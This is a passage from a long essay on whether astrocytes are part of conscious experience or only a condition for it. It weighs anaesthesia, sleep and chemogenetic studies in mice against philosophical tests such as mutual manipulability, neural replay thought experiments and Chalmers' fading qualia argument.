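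All three anaesthetics markedly suppressed calcium signals in astrocytes' cell bodies and branches. They weakened spontaneous signals as well as responses to whisker movement and to a chemical that activates astrocyte receptors. The anaesthetised mice also lacked the widespread, synchronised signals that seemed to accompany arousal in awake mice.

The anaesthetics suppressed calcium signals in astrocytes even at doses too low to change how neurons responded to the whiskers. Thrane and colleagues suggested that these drugs may sedate animals partly through astrocytes. The finding fits Pereira's theory, since the calcium signals that he thinks carry feeling disappear along with consciousness.

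However, anaesthesia left the neurons unaffected only at low doses and only in their response to whisker stimulation. In *Microglial calcium signaling is attuned to neuronal activity in awake mice*, researchers used 1.5 to 2 percent isoflurane, a dose they chose to block sensation as strongly as in surgery. It cut the calcium activity of excitatory neurons in the somatosensory cortex by 91 percent. In the 2026 study *Catecholamine modulation of frontal cortical ignition during wakefulness, sleep and anesthesia*, ketamine with xylazine, the combination Thrane's team had used, lowered the ongoing activity of neurons in a visual and a frontal area of mouse cortex below its level in non-REM sleep, which includes the deepest stages of sleep.

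### Whether a lack of norepinephrine explains the result

Thrane's team found that the astrocyte signals depended on IP3R2 but persisted when they blocked glutamate and ATP signaling nearby, so something else must have been triggering them. In 2013 Ding and colleagues, in the same laboratory, identified the trigger as norepinephrine. They blocked norepinephrine receptors and also gave mice a toxin that damages the nerve fibres of the locus coeruleus, the brainstem source of norepinephrine. The toxin removed more than 90 percent of the norepinephrine in the cortex and nearly all the astrocyte calcium signals, although the mice were awake.

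This suggests a simpler explanation for the 2012 result. Anaesthetics can reduce the activity of the neurons that release norepinephrine, and xylazine directly inhibits its release. Without norepinephrine, the large astrocyte signals stop. On this account, anaesthetics quieten astrocytes by lowering arousal, and the quiet astrocytes needn't be what makes the animal unconscious.

One of Thrane's results doesn't seem to fit, because anaesthesia also weakened the response to a chemical that activates astrocytes directly. Perhaps anaesthetics act on astrocytes themselves. Mouse astrocytes might also have gating like that which Guttenplan and colleagues found in fly astrocytes, and so respond less to other chemicals when they have been without norepinephrine.

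Whichever explanation is right, Ding's mice count against the idea that losing these signals causes unconsciousness, because they had lost nearly all of the signals and were still awake, as IP3R2 knockout mice are. The loss could still add to the effect of an anaesthetic that works mainly on neurons. If so, knockout mice should need a smaller dose than ordinary mice to lose the righting reflex.

### Neurons also respond in unconscious brains

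Thrane's comparison does not refute the neuron-only view. In the sedated animals, neurons still responded to whisker stimulation and astrocytes did not, which could suggest that astrocytes made the difference. But a normal response in a sensory area does not mean that neurons throughout the brain are working normally.

Much of the evidence against that assumption comes from other anaesthetics. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, reviews several studies in which unconscious or unresponsive brains kept their early sensory responses and lost later ones:

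- Researchers recorded from electrodes inside people's brains while playing sequences of sounds. After the people stopped responding, their auditory cortex still reacted to a sound that differed from the ones just before it. No area reacted any longer to a change in the overall pattern of the sequence.
- In macaques given propofol, a common anaesthetic, activity in the auditory cortex still revealed which sound the animal had heard. Responses in areas that handle more complex information were weak or absent.
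- In 18 surgical patients, signals from frontal to parietal cortex weakened after propofol or sevoflurane, an inhaled anaesthetic, and recovered when the patients became responsive again.

Lissek, Obenhaus and colleagues also report in *General Anesthetic Conditions Induce Network Synchrony and Disrupt Sensory Processing* (2016) that anaesthesia makes cortical neurons fire more in step, which disrupts how they process sensory information.

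We would expect this from the main neuronal theories. In global workspace theory, for example, an early response in a sensory area is unconscious unless the brain broadcasts it. The surviving response to a whisker therefore shows only that this response isn't enough for consciousness, not that neurons can't account for the loss of consciousness. Communication between distant neurons and astrocyte calcium both remain candidates, though Ding's results in awake mice count against astrocyte calcium.

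### Activating astrocytes in the basal forebrain

Comparing brain states can't establish causation, so several laboratories have altered astrocytes and measured the effect on anaesthesia. They usually inject a virus that makes astrocytes in one small region produce an artificial receptor. A drug called CNO then activates those astrocytes and should have little effect on other cells.

Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Activation of astrocytes in the basal forebrain in mice*, targeted the basal forebrain, which helps control sleep and waking. They put each mouse in a cylinder, filled it with 1.4 percent isoflurane and gave the cylinder a quarter turn every ten seconds until the mouse could not roll off its back. They also timed how long the mouse took to roll over after they stopped the gas. Some mice received a virus without the receptor that CNO activates, to check whether CNO had effects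 of its own.

| Mice | Number | Seconds to lose the righting reflex | Seconds to regain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptor and CNO | 10 | 131.5 | 497.5 |
| Receptor and salt water | 10 | 163.4 | 347.6 |
| No receptor, CNO | 8 | 150.8 | 330.8 |
| No receptor, salt water | 8 | 147.1 | 258.4 |

Mice with activated astrocytes went under anaesthesia faster and took longer to recover. The faster onset seems to come from the astrocytes, because CNO shortened the time by 32 seconds in mice with the receptor and lengthened it by 4 seconds in mice without it. The cause of the slower recovery is less certain, because CNO lengthened recovery by 150 seconds in mice with the receptor and by 72 seconds in mice without it. The 72-second increase wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that up to half the delay in mice with the receptor might have come from CNO itself rather than the astrocytes.

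The reverse experiment supports this result. Mice injected with a toxin that selectively impairs astrocytes took longer to go under (155 seconds against 137) and came round sooner (314 seconds against 367), with eight mice in each group. Brain-wave recordings were consistent with the reflex results. Under anaesthesia, activating astrocytes strengthened the slow delta waves that accompany deep anaesthesia, and the toxin weakened them.

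Activating the astrocytes altered how the mice responded to isoflurane, but it didn't measurably change their brain waves while they were awake, so it did not produce an anaesthetic-like state by itself. Lin and colleagues suspect that adenosine from the astrocytes inhibits signals to nearby neurons that promote waking, but they didn't test this by blocking adenosine.

### Activating astrocytes in regions that promote waking

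Liu and colleagues did a similar experiment in the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem region whose neurons promote waking, and got the opposite result. Mice were awake for 200 of the 240 minutes after their astrocytes were activated, compared with 97 minutes when the same mice received an inactive injection. Their REM sleep, the stage in which people have their most vivid dreams, fell from 15 minutes to less than one.

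Activating the astrocytes also made the mice more resistant to isoflurane. As the team slowly raised the dose, the concentration at which half the mice lost the righting reflex was 0.80 percent with activated astrocytes and 0.68 percent without. After half an hour at 1.4 percent, mice with activated astrocytes recovered the reflex in 112 seconds instead of 182. Deeply anaesthetised brains alternate between bursts of activity and near silence, and activating the astrocytes cut the proportion of time spent near silence from 41 percent to 10 percent. CNO didn't significantly change any of these measures in mice without the receptor.

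Liu and colleagues also tried to inhibit the astrocytes, using a different artificial receptor that quietens neurons. The mice spent less time awake and regained the righting reflex only at a lower concentration of isoflurane. But Lin and colleagues point out that this receptor releases calcium in astrocytes, just as the activating one does, so they used a toxin instead. If so, two receptors that both raise calcium had opposite effects in the parabrachial nucleus. Guttenplan and colleagues' fly experiments, in which similar calcium signals had different effects, suggest that this is possible.

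Astrocytes in the paraventricular thalamus, a small region near the middle of the brain, also speed recovery from anaesthesia. Kordas describes an experiment where activating them helped animals wake from sevoflurane. Reducing their Kir4.1 potassium channels, which are part of the cells' ordinary housekeeping, had the same effect. The change worked mainly through one group of neurons that sends signals to the prefrontal cortex.

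### Why the effects differ by region

Astrocyte activation therefore has no single effect on consciousness. Its effect seems to depend on the neurons nearby:

| Region | What its neurons do | Effect of activating its astrocytes |
|---|---|---|
| Basal forebrain | Some promote waking and others sleep | Faster loss of the righting reflex, slower recovery |
| Ventrolateral preoptic area | Promote sleep | More sleep |
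| Parabrachial nucleus | Promote waking | More waking, faster recovery |
| Paraventricular thalamus | Promote waking | Faster recovery |

In the last three regions, activating the astrocytes had the same effect as activating the neurons. The review *Involvement of the parabrachial nucleus in emergence from general anesthesia* reports that using light to activate the nerve fibres from the parabrachial nucleus to two other arousal centres also helped mice wake from isoflurane. Neither this nor activating the astrocytes changed how quickly the mice lost consciousness at a fixed dose. The review *Modulatory mechanism of the paraventricular thalamus (PVT) under general anesthesia* reports that activating that region's excitatory neurons delayed the loss of the righting reflex under sevoflurane and sped recovery, while inhibiting them had the opposite effects.

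The regulatory view predicts this pattern. If astrocytes act on whichever neurons surround them, activating them should promote waking in one place and sleep in another. If more astrocyte activity simply meant more consciousness, activating basal forebrain astrocytes should not have deepened anaesthesia. Robertson, who thinks experience occurs in the cortex, could reply that these regions lie outside it and that changing them only changes what reaches it. That is reasonable, but then he can't count these experiments as support either.

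Other changes to astrocytes also alter anaesthesia by affecting neurons or metabolism. Kordas describes mice whose astrocytes lacked *Ndufs4*, a gene that cells need to produce energy normally. These mice were anaesthetised at almost the usual dose of isoflurane, but woke only when the dose fell lower than usual. In another experiment, researchers disrupted Ezrin, a protein that helps astrocytes reshape their fine branches. The astrocytes then touched synapses less, nearby neurons became harder to excite, and the animals were more sensitive to sevoflurane.

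Removing microglia makes mice slower to lose consciousness under anaesthesia and quicker to wake, but few people would infer from this that microglia have experiences. Many parts of the brain can shift the dose at which an animal loses consciousness, so a cell's ability to do so is weak evidence that it takes part in experience.

### Astrocyte calcium during sleep

Natural sleep avoids one problem with anaesthesia, because no drug is present to act on astrocytes directly. For *A role for astroglial calcium in mammalian sleep and sleep regulation* (2020), Ingiosi, Hayworth and colleagues attached miniature microscopes to the heads of six mice and imaged astrocytes in the frontal cortex as the animals moved about and slept. Calcium signals were most frequent and strongest in waking. The average signal was 56 percent as large as in waking during non-REM sleep, and 48 percent as large during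 REM sleep.

Astrocyte calcium signals were lowest in REM sleep, when people most often report vivid dreams, whereas dreamless sleep occurs mostly in non-REM. If mice also dream in REM sleep, their astrocyte calcium was lowest when they were probably having more experiences than in the rest of sleep, so it did not consistently follow consciousness. Neuronal activity fits better, because the 2026 study of visual and frontal cortex found more ongoing activity in REM than in non-REM sleep.

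Norepinephrine explains the astrocyte pattern more easily than experience does, because the neurons that release it nearly stop firing in REM sleep. The result is especially awkward for Pereira. Nightmares happen mainly in REM sleep, yet his theory attributes their terror to large patterns of astrocyte calcium. He could reply that nobody has imaged astrocytes in a dreaming person, or that a weak pattern might still carry a strong feeling. The second reply would weaken his claim that the size of the signal matters.

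Calcium also varied within non-REM sleep. It was highest at the start of the mice's daily rest period, when they needed sleep most, and fell as that need fell. When Ingiosi's team kept mice awake for six hours, calcium in the fine branches was higher than normal during the sleep that followed. Sleep is usually deepest after such a loss, so here higher calcium accompanied less awareness, if awareness changed at all. Astrocyte calcium seems to reflect how much sleep an animal needs as well as whether it is awake.

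Astrocytes also appear to influence how the brain responds to the need for sleep. Mice compensated less for lost sleep after researchers reduced calcium in their astrocytes by genetically removing STIM1, a protein that helps cells refill their calcium stores.

Lin and colleagues also cite work in which disabling an astrocyte calcium pathway impaired slow-wave sleep, the deep part of non-REM sleep. The animals still slept and woke, but they had more brief awakenings, which shows that the missing signals normally help to keep sleep stable. Together the experiments suggest that astrocytes help to regulate sleep, but not that their calcium signals are what distinguishes a conscious brain from an unconscious one.

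### Astrocytes and slow rhythms in the cortex

During deep sleep and some kinds of anaesthesia, large groups of cortical neurons fall silent and resume firing together about once a second or less often. In 2016 Kira Poskanzer and Rafael Yuste investigated whether astrocytes help start this slow oscillation. They imaged astrocytes in the cortex of living mice while recording from nearby neurons, and found that astrocyte calcium rose before the neurons shifted into the slow rhythm.

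Poskanzer and Yuste then used light to activate the astrocytes, which switched the local neurons into the same slow rhythm. The shift came with a rise in glutamate outside the cells, which activating the astrocytes could produce. They concluded that astrocytes can trigger the slow state by changing the amount of glutamate around neurons. The activation experiment supports a causal role much more strongly than timing alone would.

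Pereira expects astrocyte calcium to rise with the fast rhythms of waking, but in this experiment it rose before a slow rhythm and could cause that rhythm. The experiment doesn't show that astrocytes can make an animal unconscious, because it concerned a local patch of cortex, and resting awake animals also have periods of slower, more synchronised activity.

This result seems to contradict the sleep recordings, because astrocyte calcium is highest in waking yet can push the cortex towards a sleep-like rhythm. *Norepinephrine links astrocytic activity to regulation of cortical state*, a study of the visual cortex in mice, suggests how both can be true. Norepinephrine released during arousal makes cortical neurons less synchronised. Astrocytes respond to the same arousal, but their calcium signals come as the burst of neuronal activity fades and the two hemispheres become synchronised again.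 Deleting one type of norepinephrine receptor only from astrocytes increased the neurons' response to arousal and impaired the return to synchrony.

Astrocytes would then act as a delayed brake, much as astroglia do in zebrafish that give up swimming. On this reading, the large surge of astrocyte calcium in a startled mouse helps its cortex settle again. The surge would be large during waking because that is when arousal needs correcting.

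### Proteins in waking, sleeping and anaesthetised astrocytes

Sleep and anaesthesia might change more in astrocytes than calcium. In *State-Dependent Remodeling of Astrocytic Proteome and Phosphorylation Signaling Networks*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) measured thousands of proteins in astrocytes from the cortex of two-week-old rats. Three rats had been awake for two hours, with an experimenter touching them gently every ten minutes. Three had slept, and three had breathed 2.5 percent sevoflurane, an anaesthetic. The team counted a protein as changed if its amount differed at least 1.5-fold between groups, with *p* below 0.05. They also looked at phosphorylation, a chemical tag that cells add to proteins to alter how the proteins work.

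| Comparison | Proteins that increased | Proteins that decreased | Phosphorylation sites that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep against waking | 65 | 183 | 256 |
| Sevoflurane against waking | 103 | 121 | 359 |
| Sevoflurane against sleep | 34 | 39 | 169 |

Astrocytes during sleep and under anaesthesia differed less from each other than either did from astrocytes during wakefulness. One could look for a chemical signature of unconsciousness among the changes that sleep and anaesthesia share. In both states, for example, astrocytes had less of two structural proteins, keratin 1 and keratin 10, a decrease that Su and colleagues link to changes in the cells' shape.

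The keratin result needs checking because both keratins are best known as skin proteins, and traces of skin often contaminate measurements of this kind. The lists of changed proteins also include haemoglobin, which comes from red blood cells, and proteins typical of mast cells, which are immune cells, so the samples may have contained more than astrocytes. Su and colleagues plan to test the keratin result with a different method.

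The team also acknowledges that three animals per group is few, that juvenile astrocytes differ from adult ones, and that their data show associations rather than causes. Timing is another limitation, because they took samples after two hours, but sevoflurane makes a rat unresponsive within minutes. Many of the protein changes probably came after the loss of consciousness and resulted from lying still, breathing gas or missing the usual sensory input. Samples taken as the animals went under could reveal earlier changes, which would be more informative.

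### Evidence from people

People can say afterwards whether they experienced anything, which would solve the main problem with the righting reflex. But nobody seems to have imaged astrocyte calcium in a person falling asleep or going under anaesthesia, so the human evidence is indirect.

Lin and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which caffeine helped people wake faster from isoflurane anaesthesia. Since caffeine blocks adenosine receptors, the result fits the idea that adenosine from astrocytes helps to suppress brain activity under anaesthesia. But the trial doesn't show that astrocytes were involved, because the adenosine could also come from neurons, and Lin and colleagues cite evidence in their introduction that caffeine speeds recovery through several pathways.

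Studies of patients also show that movement is an unreliable sign of consciousness. During many operations, anaesthetists give a drug that paralyses the muscles. In the isolated forearm technique, they first inflate a cuff around one arm to keep the drug out, so the patient can still squeeze a hand when asked. Kordas reports a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients, or 35 percent, responded at some point while supposedly unconscious. The studies were mostly of low quality and varied widely. Even so, some patients who appeared unconscious could evidently understand a request, and a mouse that fails to right itself might also be more aware than it looks.

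Some researchers instead wake people repeatedly during sedation or sleep and ask what was going through their minds. This separates people who had no experience from those who were dreaming but unaware of the room. Kordas reports that none of ten measures of brain waves cleanly distinguished the two groups, though many partly tracked whether people were in touch with their surroundings. Astrocyte calcium responds strongly to arousal, so it may have the same limitation. If it falls in a mouse, researchers can't tell from that alone whether the animal has lost all experience or only its contact with the world.

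Volunteers given enough ketamine to become unresponsive later described vivid experiences, unlike those given propofol or xenon. Ketamine combined with xylazine also suppressed astrocyte calcium signaling in Thrane's mice. If ketamine alone does the same in people, they can have vivid experiences with very little astrocyte calcium signaling. However, xylazine may have caused much of the suppression in the mice by reducing norepinephrine. Imaging astrocytes in mice given only ketamine would show whether it suppresses the large calcium signals by itself.

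## Whether astrocytes are part of experience or only a condition for it

Activating astrocytes can make a mouse wake sooner from an anaesthetic, so astrocytes can influence consciousness. That doesn't make them part of it.

The claim that experience needs astrocytes could mean three things:

- On the enabling reading, astrocytes keep neurons working and the experience depends on what the neurons do. Astrocytes matter in the way that the blood supply does.
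- On the role reading, astrocytes are part of experience because of the job they do, such as combining signals from many synapses. Anything else that did this job could take their place.
- On the physical reading, astrocytes are part of experience because of the kind of physical process that occurs in them, such as a wave of ions. A device that did the same job by other means would not produce the experience.

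A violin concerto has all three kinds of ingredient. The audience needs the hall's heating, but the heating is not part of the music. The soloist is part of the performance because of the role they play, so another violinist could replace them. The violin matters because of the kind of instrument it is, since the same notes on a synthesiser would not be a violin concerto.

The role reading suits functionalists, and the physical reading suits type identity theorists.

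### What Robertson and Pereira need

Robertson can't accept the enabling reading, because he calls his theory "non-neuronal" and says that the astrocyte network expresses consciousness electrically. He doesn't choose between the role and physical readings. His binding argument, which makes the network important for combining information, favours the role reading, and so does his claim that the network has "massive computational power". But if combining information is what matters, neurons that could combine it would do just as well. His points about seamless territories, gap junctions and uniform voltage fit the physical reading better.

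Pereira's theory requires astrocytes to be part of feeling, though not of the information that accompanies it. In his account, they evaluate a scene and adjust neurons accordingly, which a device could also do. But his requirement of a continuous wave and his prediction about digital machines with living tissue both depend on the physical process itself, not only the function it performs.

The readings differ only when neurons carry on as before:

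| Situation | Enabling reading | Role reading | Physical reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrocytes stop working and neurons fail | Experience stops | Experience stops | Experience stops |
| Astrocytes fall silent but neurons fire as before | No change | Experience changes or stops | Experience changes or stops |
| Devices do the astrocytes' job and neurons fire as before | No change | No change | Experience changes or stops |

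### Why removing astrocytes settles little

Researchers looking for the neural correlates of consciousness have long had to separate the brain activity that matters most from the other conditions that consciousness requires. The 2015 paper *Consciousness* lists some of these enabling factors. The heart must supply the brain with oxygenated blood, certain groups of brainstem cells must be active, and neurons must release acetylcholine in the cortex and thalamus. Since a chemical signal between cells can be an enabling factor, signaling alone wouldn't make astrocytes part of experience.

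*Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision* (2014) defines a prerequisite as a brain event without which, in a given experiment, the activity underlying the experience would not arise. If that activity arose anyway, the experience would still occur, unchanged. To find out whether astrocytes are only a prerequisite, we would therefore need to see whether the experience stays the same when the same neuronal activity occurs without them. Removing astrocytes doesn't show this, because it changes the neurons too.

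Philosopher Ned Block's distinction between total and core correlates doesn't help much in deciding whether astrocytes are part of experience. The total correlate is enough on its own for an experience. The core is the part that distinguishes one experience from another, such as seeing a face from seeing a house, and Block treats the rest as enabling conditions. An astrocyte signal that kept the brain conscious without affecting what it was conscious of would therefore be an enabling condition by definition. Mckilliam (2024), in *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle*, objects that this hides the question of what makes brain activity conscious at all, since the brain can represent a face unconsciously.

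Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, explains why neither correlation nor loss of function is enough to show that brain activity is part of an experience. Many brain areas change their activity along with what a person sees, but some may only feed into the experience or result from it. If researchers switch off one of these areas and the experience disappears, its activity might have been "necessary and supportive" without being part of the experience.

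Miller also warns against the opposite mistake. If an experience survives the loss of some activity, that activity might still have been part of it, because the brain might have had more than it needed. He compares this to the game Jenga, in which a tower can stay standing after players remove blocks that were part of it.

Someone could use this to defend astrocyte theories against the evidence from IP3R2 knockout mice, which wake, explore and learn without large calcium waves. The waves might normally be part of experience, with smaller signals sufficing when the waves are missing. But this possibility gives no reason to think that the waves are part of experience, and one could defend almost any brain process in the same way.

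Miller thinks combining silencing with activation would work better. Researchers would silence all the activity that goes with a particular experience, leave the general conditions for being awake in place, and then activate one piece of that activity at a time. If the person reported the experience, that piece would very probably be part of it.

To test whether astrocytes are part of experience, researchers could silence the neurons that normally respond to red and make the astrocytes around them produce their usual response. It would be remarkable if the person still reported seeing red. If they didn't, the result would be hard to interpret, because silencing the neurons might also have cut the route from the astrocytes to the neurons that control speech. Researchers would also have to decide beforehand whether to leave astrocytes running as a general condition or silence them as part of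 the experience, which is the question they are trying to answer.

### Craver's test of mutual manipulability

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a general test for whether something is a working part of a mechanism. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* gives its two conditions. The thing must be a part of the whole, and it must be possible to change what the whole does by changing the part, and to change the part by changing what the whole does.

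Mckilliam illustrates this with spatial memory in rats. Activity in the hippocampus changes when rats find their way through a familiar maze, and inhibiting the hippocampus makes them worse at it. Together, these results suggest that the hippocampus is part of the mechanism. The fusiform face area passes the test in a similar way, because its activity rises when people become aware of a face and stimulating it electrically can make a face seem to change shape.

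Astrocytes also seem to pass this test, at least for the level of consciousness. Activating astrocytes in some regions makes mice wake sooner from anaesthesia, and waking or startling a mouse raises calcium in its cortical astrocytes. But blood flow passes too, since stopping it ends experience and looking at something increases flow to the visual cortex.

Mckilliam discusses a similar problem with a candle and the oxygen in a room. Lighting the candle lowers the oxygen, and lowering the oxygen changes the flame, but we don't usually count oxygen as part of the flame's burning. Craver can exclude the oxygen by requiring that a part lie inside the whole. That requirement helps less with the brain, because blood vessels run throughout the cortex, as astrocytes do.

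Something can also fail the test and still be a part. Myelin, the insulation around many nerve fibres, speeds up impulses, but an impulse doesn't detectably change how well it insulates. Mckilliam still thinks myelin is plausibly part of the neuron. An astrocyte that did something steady and essential might fail the test for the same reason.

Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini object to the test itself, arguing that nobody can change a whole and its part independently, as a clean experiment would require. Craver, Glennan and Povich reply to criticism of this kind in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. Mckilliam leaves that dispute aside and treats the test as a useful but fallible guide. He adds that researchers can't use it to determine whether an experiment has changed an experience or only the report of it, which they need to know before they can apply the test.

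He therefore also looks at how specific and systematic an effect is. Cutting the electricity to a house silences the radio, but it also turns off the fridge and the lights. The radio's volume knob affects only the radio, and each position gives a different loudness. Most known effects of astrocytes on consciousness are more like cutting the electricity, because they make an animal more or less awake. The astrocytes linked to particular memories had more specific effects, but they excited the neurons that belong to those memories.

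Even if astrocytes affect consciousness only broadly, they could still be part of experience, just as a radio's on/off switch is part of the radio. It would be much stronger evidence that they are part of it if changing a pattern of astrocyte signals predictably changed one specific aspect of experience, such as a colour or a feeling.

### Changing astrocytes while neurons fire as before

The most informative experiment would change astrocyte signals without changing neuronal firing. Nobody can do this in a whole brain, but *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) describes a thought experiment that comes close. A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while a device records every impulse in every neuron. The device then replays the impulses in the same neurons using a voltage clamp, a standard laboratory technique that injects current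 to hold a cell's voltage at chosen values. The participant presses the button again, because the device also drives the neurons that move her finger.

Gidon and colleagues ask whether she sees green during the replay. They then imagine blocking the receptors through which neurons affect one another, and finally cutting out the visual cortex and replaying its impulses separately. The button press stays the same throughout, but theories of consciousness disagree about when the experience ends. Integrated information theory implies that it ends as soon as the replay begins, because neurons no longer influence one another. Recurrent processing theory gives no clear reason for it to end at all.

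Robertson's theory instead implies that the participant should still see green during the replay, because her astrocytes would still receive transmitter even with the neurons' receptors blocked. Her experience should change when the visual cortex is cut out, because that would break its gap junctions with the rest of the network.

Gidon and colleagues mention that glial activity could be added to the processes under study. To test the three readings, researchers could replay the same impulses twice, once with the astrocytes responding as usual and once with a drug blocking their calcium release and gap junctions. On the enabling reading, the participant should have the same experience both times if the neurons stay healthy. On the physical reading, her experience should change in the second run.

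She would press the button in both cases. If she described the light aloud, she would use the same words and tone of voice, because the same impulses would reach the same muscles. Her reports therefore could not reveal a change in her experience.

If researchers changed a person's astrocytes and let her neurons respond, her report might change, but so would her neurons' firing. Regulation of neurons would then be enough to explain the new report. So researchers would have evidence that her experience changed only if the firing changed, and that evidence wouldn't favour astrocytes being part of experience over being only a condition for it.

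The dilemma doesn't show that astrocytes play no part in experience. Whatever causes an experience, people report it through neurons that drive muscles. Neurons in the visual cortex also affect what people say by changing the firing of other neurons, and nobody concludes that the visual cortex only regulates speech. The visual cortex is a good candidate for being part of experience because its activity closely matches the details of what people see, and astrocytes would need similar evidence.

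### Possible ways round the dilemma

Researchers could hold only some of the neurons fixed, replaying the impulses in the visual cortex and changing the astrocytes there while leaving the neurons involved in speech free to respond. If the participant then called the green light grey, changes in the firing of visual neurons couldn't be the reason.

But astrocytes can weaken a synapse without changing how often the sending neuron fires, as they do in response to norepinephrine in slices of mouse hippocampus. A changed report might therefore mean only that the speech areas received a weaker signal from the visual cortex. Researchers would have to hold transmitter release fixed too. If the report still changed, astrocytes would be carrying information about colour by a route of their own. That would be a major discovery, but it wouldn't prove that the astrocytes were experiencing the colour.

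Looking for signs other than reports doesn't help. In experiments of the kind discussed in *The No-Report Paradigm* (2022), researchers infer what someone sees from, for example, their eye movements or pupil size, so that they don't mistake the brain activity behind a report for the activity behind the experience. But neurons also control the eyes and pupils, so if every neuron fires as before, these signs will stay the same.

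A better option is to ask the participant after the replay ends. She might say that the light had turned grey and that she had been unable to say so at the time. For her to report this, the change in astrocytes would have to leave a trace that her neurons could later use. Regulation could explain one such remark, since astrocytes might have altered her synapses and so changed what she remembered. It would be a less natural explanation if each pattern of astrocyte activity reliably led to its own description, such as "greyer" after one and "more frightening" after another. Such a result would most support Pereira's theory, in which astrocyte patterns determine how a scene feels.

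*Does neural computation feel like something?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025) describes a type of clamp that monitors each neuron and injects current only when its voltage departs from the recording. This clamp could help researchers separate astrocyte signals that regulate neurons from those that don't. They could change the astrocytes and measure how much extra current the clamp needed. A large amount would show that the astrocytes were pushing the neurons towards different activity. If the clamp needed none, the astrocyte signals weren't affecting the neurons' voltage at that moment.

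### Why the clamp is a poor test of the role reading

The 2025 paper also shows that the clamp may alter experience even before anyone manipulates an astrocyte. Gidon and colleagues simulated a visual system with two inputs and five cortical neurons. A green light activated both inputs and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue activated at most one input and one cortical neuron. They recorded the response to green and played it back with the monitoring clamp.

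When the light was red during the replay, the clamp supplied the missing current and all five neurons fired as if it were green. When the light was green, the clamp injected no current. The neurons affected one another just as they had without the clamp, but they could no longer respond differently to another colour.

For many functionalists, a system's role includes what it would do in other circumstances. They would have to say that the clamp changed the system's role, and perhaps its experience, even while the clamp did nothing. Gidon and colleagues see this as a paradox and a reason to doubt that computation is the source of consciousness. A functionalist can reply that unused abilities are real features of a system, but still has to explain how losing one could change what someone feels now.

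The same problem affects the astrocyte experiment. Astrocytes can't influence neurons whose activity a clamp has fixed, so they would lose that part of their role even in the run where they aren't blocked. A proponent of the role reading could therefore expect the participant's experience to change in both runs, so the comparison tests the physical reading better than the role reading.

A different experiment might help show whether astrocytes play a role in experience itself or only enable it. Blood supply can usually do its job without carrying detailed information about what a person is seeing. To test whether astrocytes are similar, researchers could silence their signals while artificially keeping potassium, glutamate, fuel and other chemicals at steady, suitable levels. If perception remained normal, the astrocytes' changing signals would look unnecessary, and the support they give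 neurons would look like a background condition. If perception failed until researchers supplied the right signal at the right time and place, astrocytes would look more like a working part of experience.

This wouldn't be conclusive, because blood flow also adjusts to local activity. But we would expect different results under the two readings, and the answer could be a matter of degree. Astrocytes might be a background condition for seeing but an active part of the system that sustains fear.

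### Replacing astrocytes one by one

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers makes an argument that bears on the physical reading. He defends the principle that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation, meaning the same pattern of causes and effects among their parts, have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. He imagines silicon chips gradually replacing a person's neurons, and adds in parentheses that chips would replace glia too if glia play a significant role.

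We can apply the argument to astrocytes alone:

1. Suppose the physical reading is true, so that a brain with artificial astrocytes would have no experience.
2. Replace one astrocyte with a device that takes up and releases the same substances in the same places at the same times. The neurons around it fire as before.
3. Continue until no astrocytes remain. The person says and does the same things as they would have done otherwise.
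4. Experience was there at the start and has gone by the end, so it either vanished suddenly or faded.
5. If it vanished suddenly, a single device among tens of billions made the difference. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because no known fundamental law of nature has a jump of that kind.
6. If it faded, there was a stage at which the person saw pale pink and sincerely insisted that they saw bright red. They were attentive and rational, and wrong about nearly everything they were experiencing.
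7. This is also hard to believe, so the physical reading is probably false.

In Chalmers's other version, a switch moves control back and forth between a small part of the brain and an artificial copy of it. If the two produced different experiences, a person's experience of an apple might change from red to blue and back while they stared at it, without their noticing. An astrocyte version would switch only the astrocytes and leave every neuron in place.

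Robertson could reply that beliefs, like experiences, occur in astrocytes. The person in step 6 wouldn't be wrong about their experience, because their beliefs would have changed too. But they would go on talking, planning and answering questions sensibly while no longer believing what they said. John Searle imagined a similar case, in which a person going blind during the replacement hears their own voice say that it sees a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the remaining neurons could correspond to the person's new alarm, since those neurons are behaving as usual. In the astrocyte version, Robertson would have to locate the alarm in the remaining astrocytes and explain why it never affects the neurons.

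A sceptic can also question the person's reports as evidence, because the neurons would produce the same reports whether or not the artificial astrocytes supported experience. Chalmers admits that he can't prove his principle, but he argues that anyone who rejects it must accept that rational, attentive people could be completely mistaken about their own experience.

Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, tries to avoid that consequence. His reply allows that the boundary between conscious and unconscious may be vague, and assumes that conscious neural activity has a holistic structure, meaning roughly that what one part contributes depends on the whole it belongs to. Mogensen calls his reliance on that assumption the reply's greatest weakness. Robertson might find the idea attractive, because he already describes the astrocyte network as a single electrical unit. But he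 would have to show that experience has this structure in astrocytes, and uniform voltage alone doesn't show that.

Even if Chalmers is right, we can't use his argument to determine whether astrocytes are part of experience, because both readings predict that the person would notice nothing when devices replaced the astrocytes. On the enabling reading, the devices would keep the neurons working and experience would continue, while on the role reading they would take over the astrocytes' part in experience.

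The argument also depends on how much the devices copy. Chalmers requires a copy detailed enough to preserve all of a person's abilities and tendencies to act. If signals between astrocytes eventually affect neurons, the devices must also pass those signals to one another. If some signals never affect neurons, a device could leave them out without changing the person's behaviour. Robertson could say that experience depends on those signals, but that would make experience irrelevant to what people say.

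### Whether anything else could do an astrocyte's job

Some philosophers doubt that anyone could build such devices from other materials. Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that what a part does limits what it can be made of. Simple examples such as mousetraps hide this, because they can be made from many materials. The brain's parts usually do several things at once, and evolution has left its metabolism and information processing closely intertwined.

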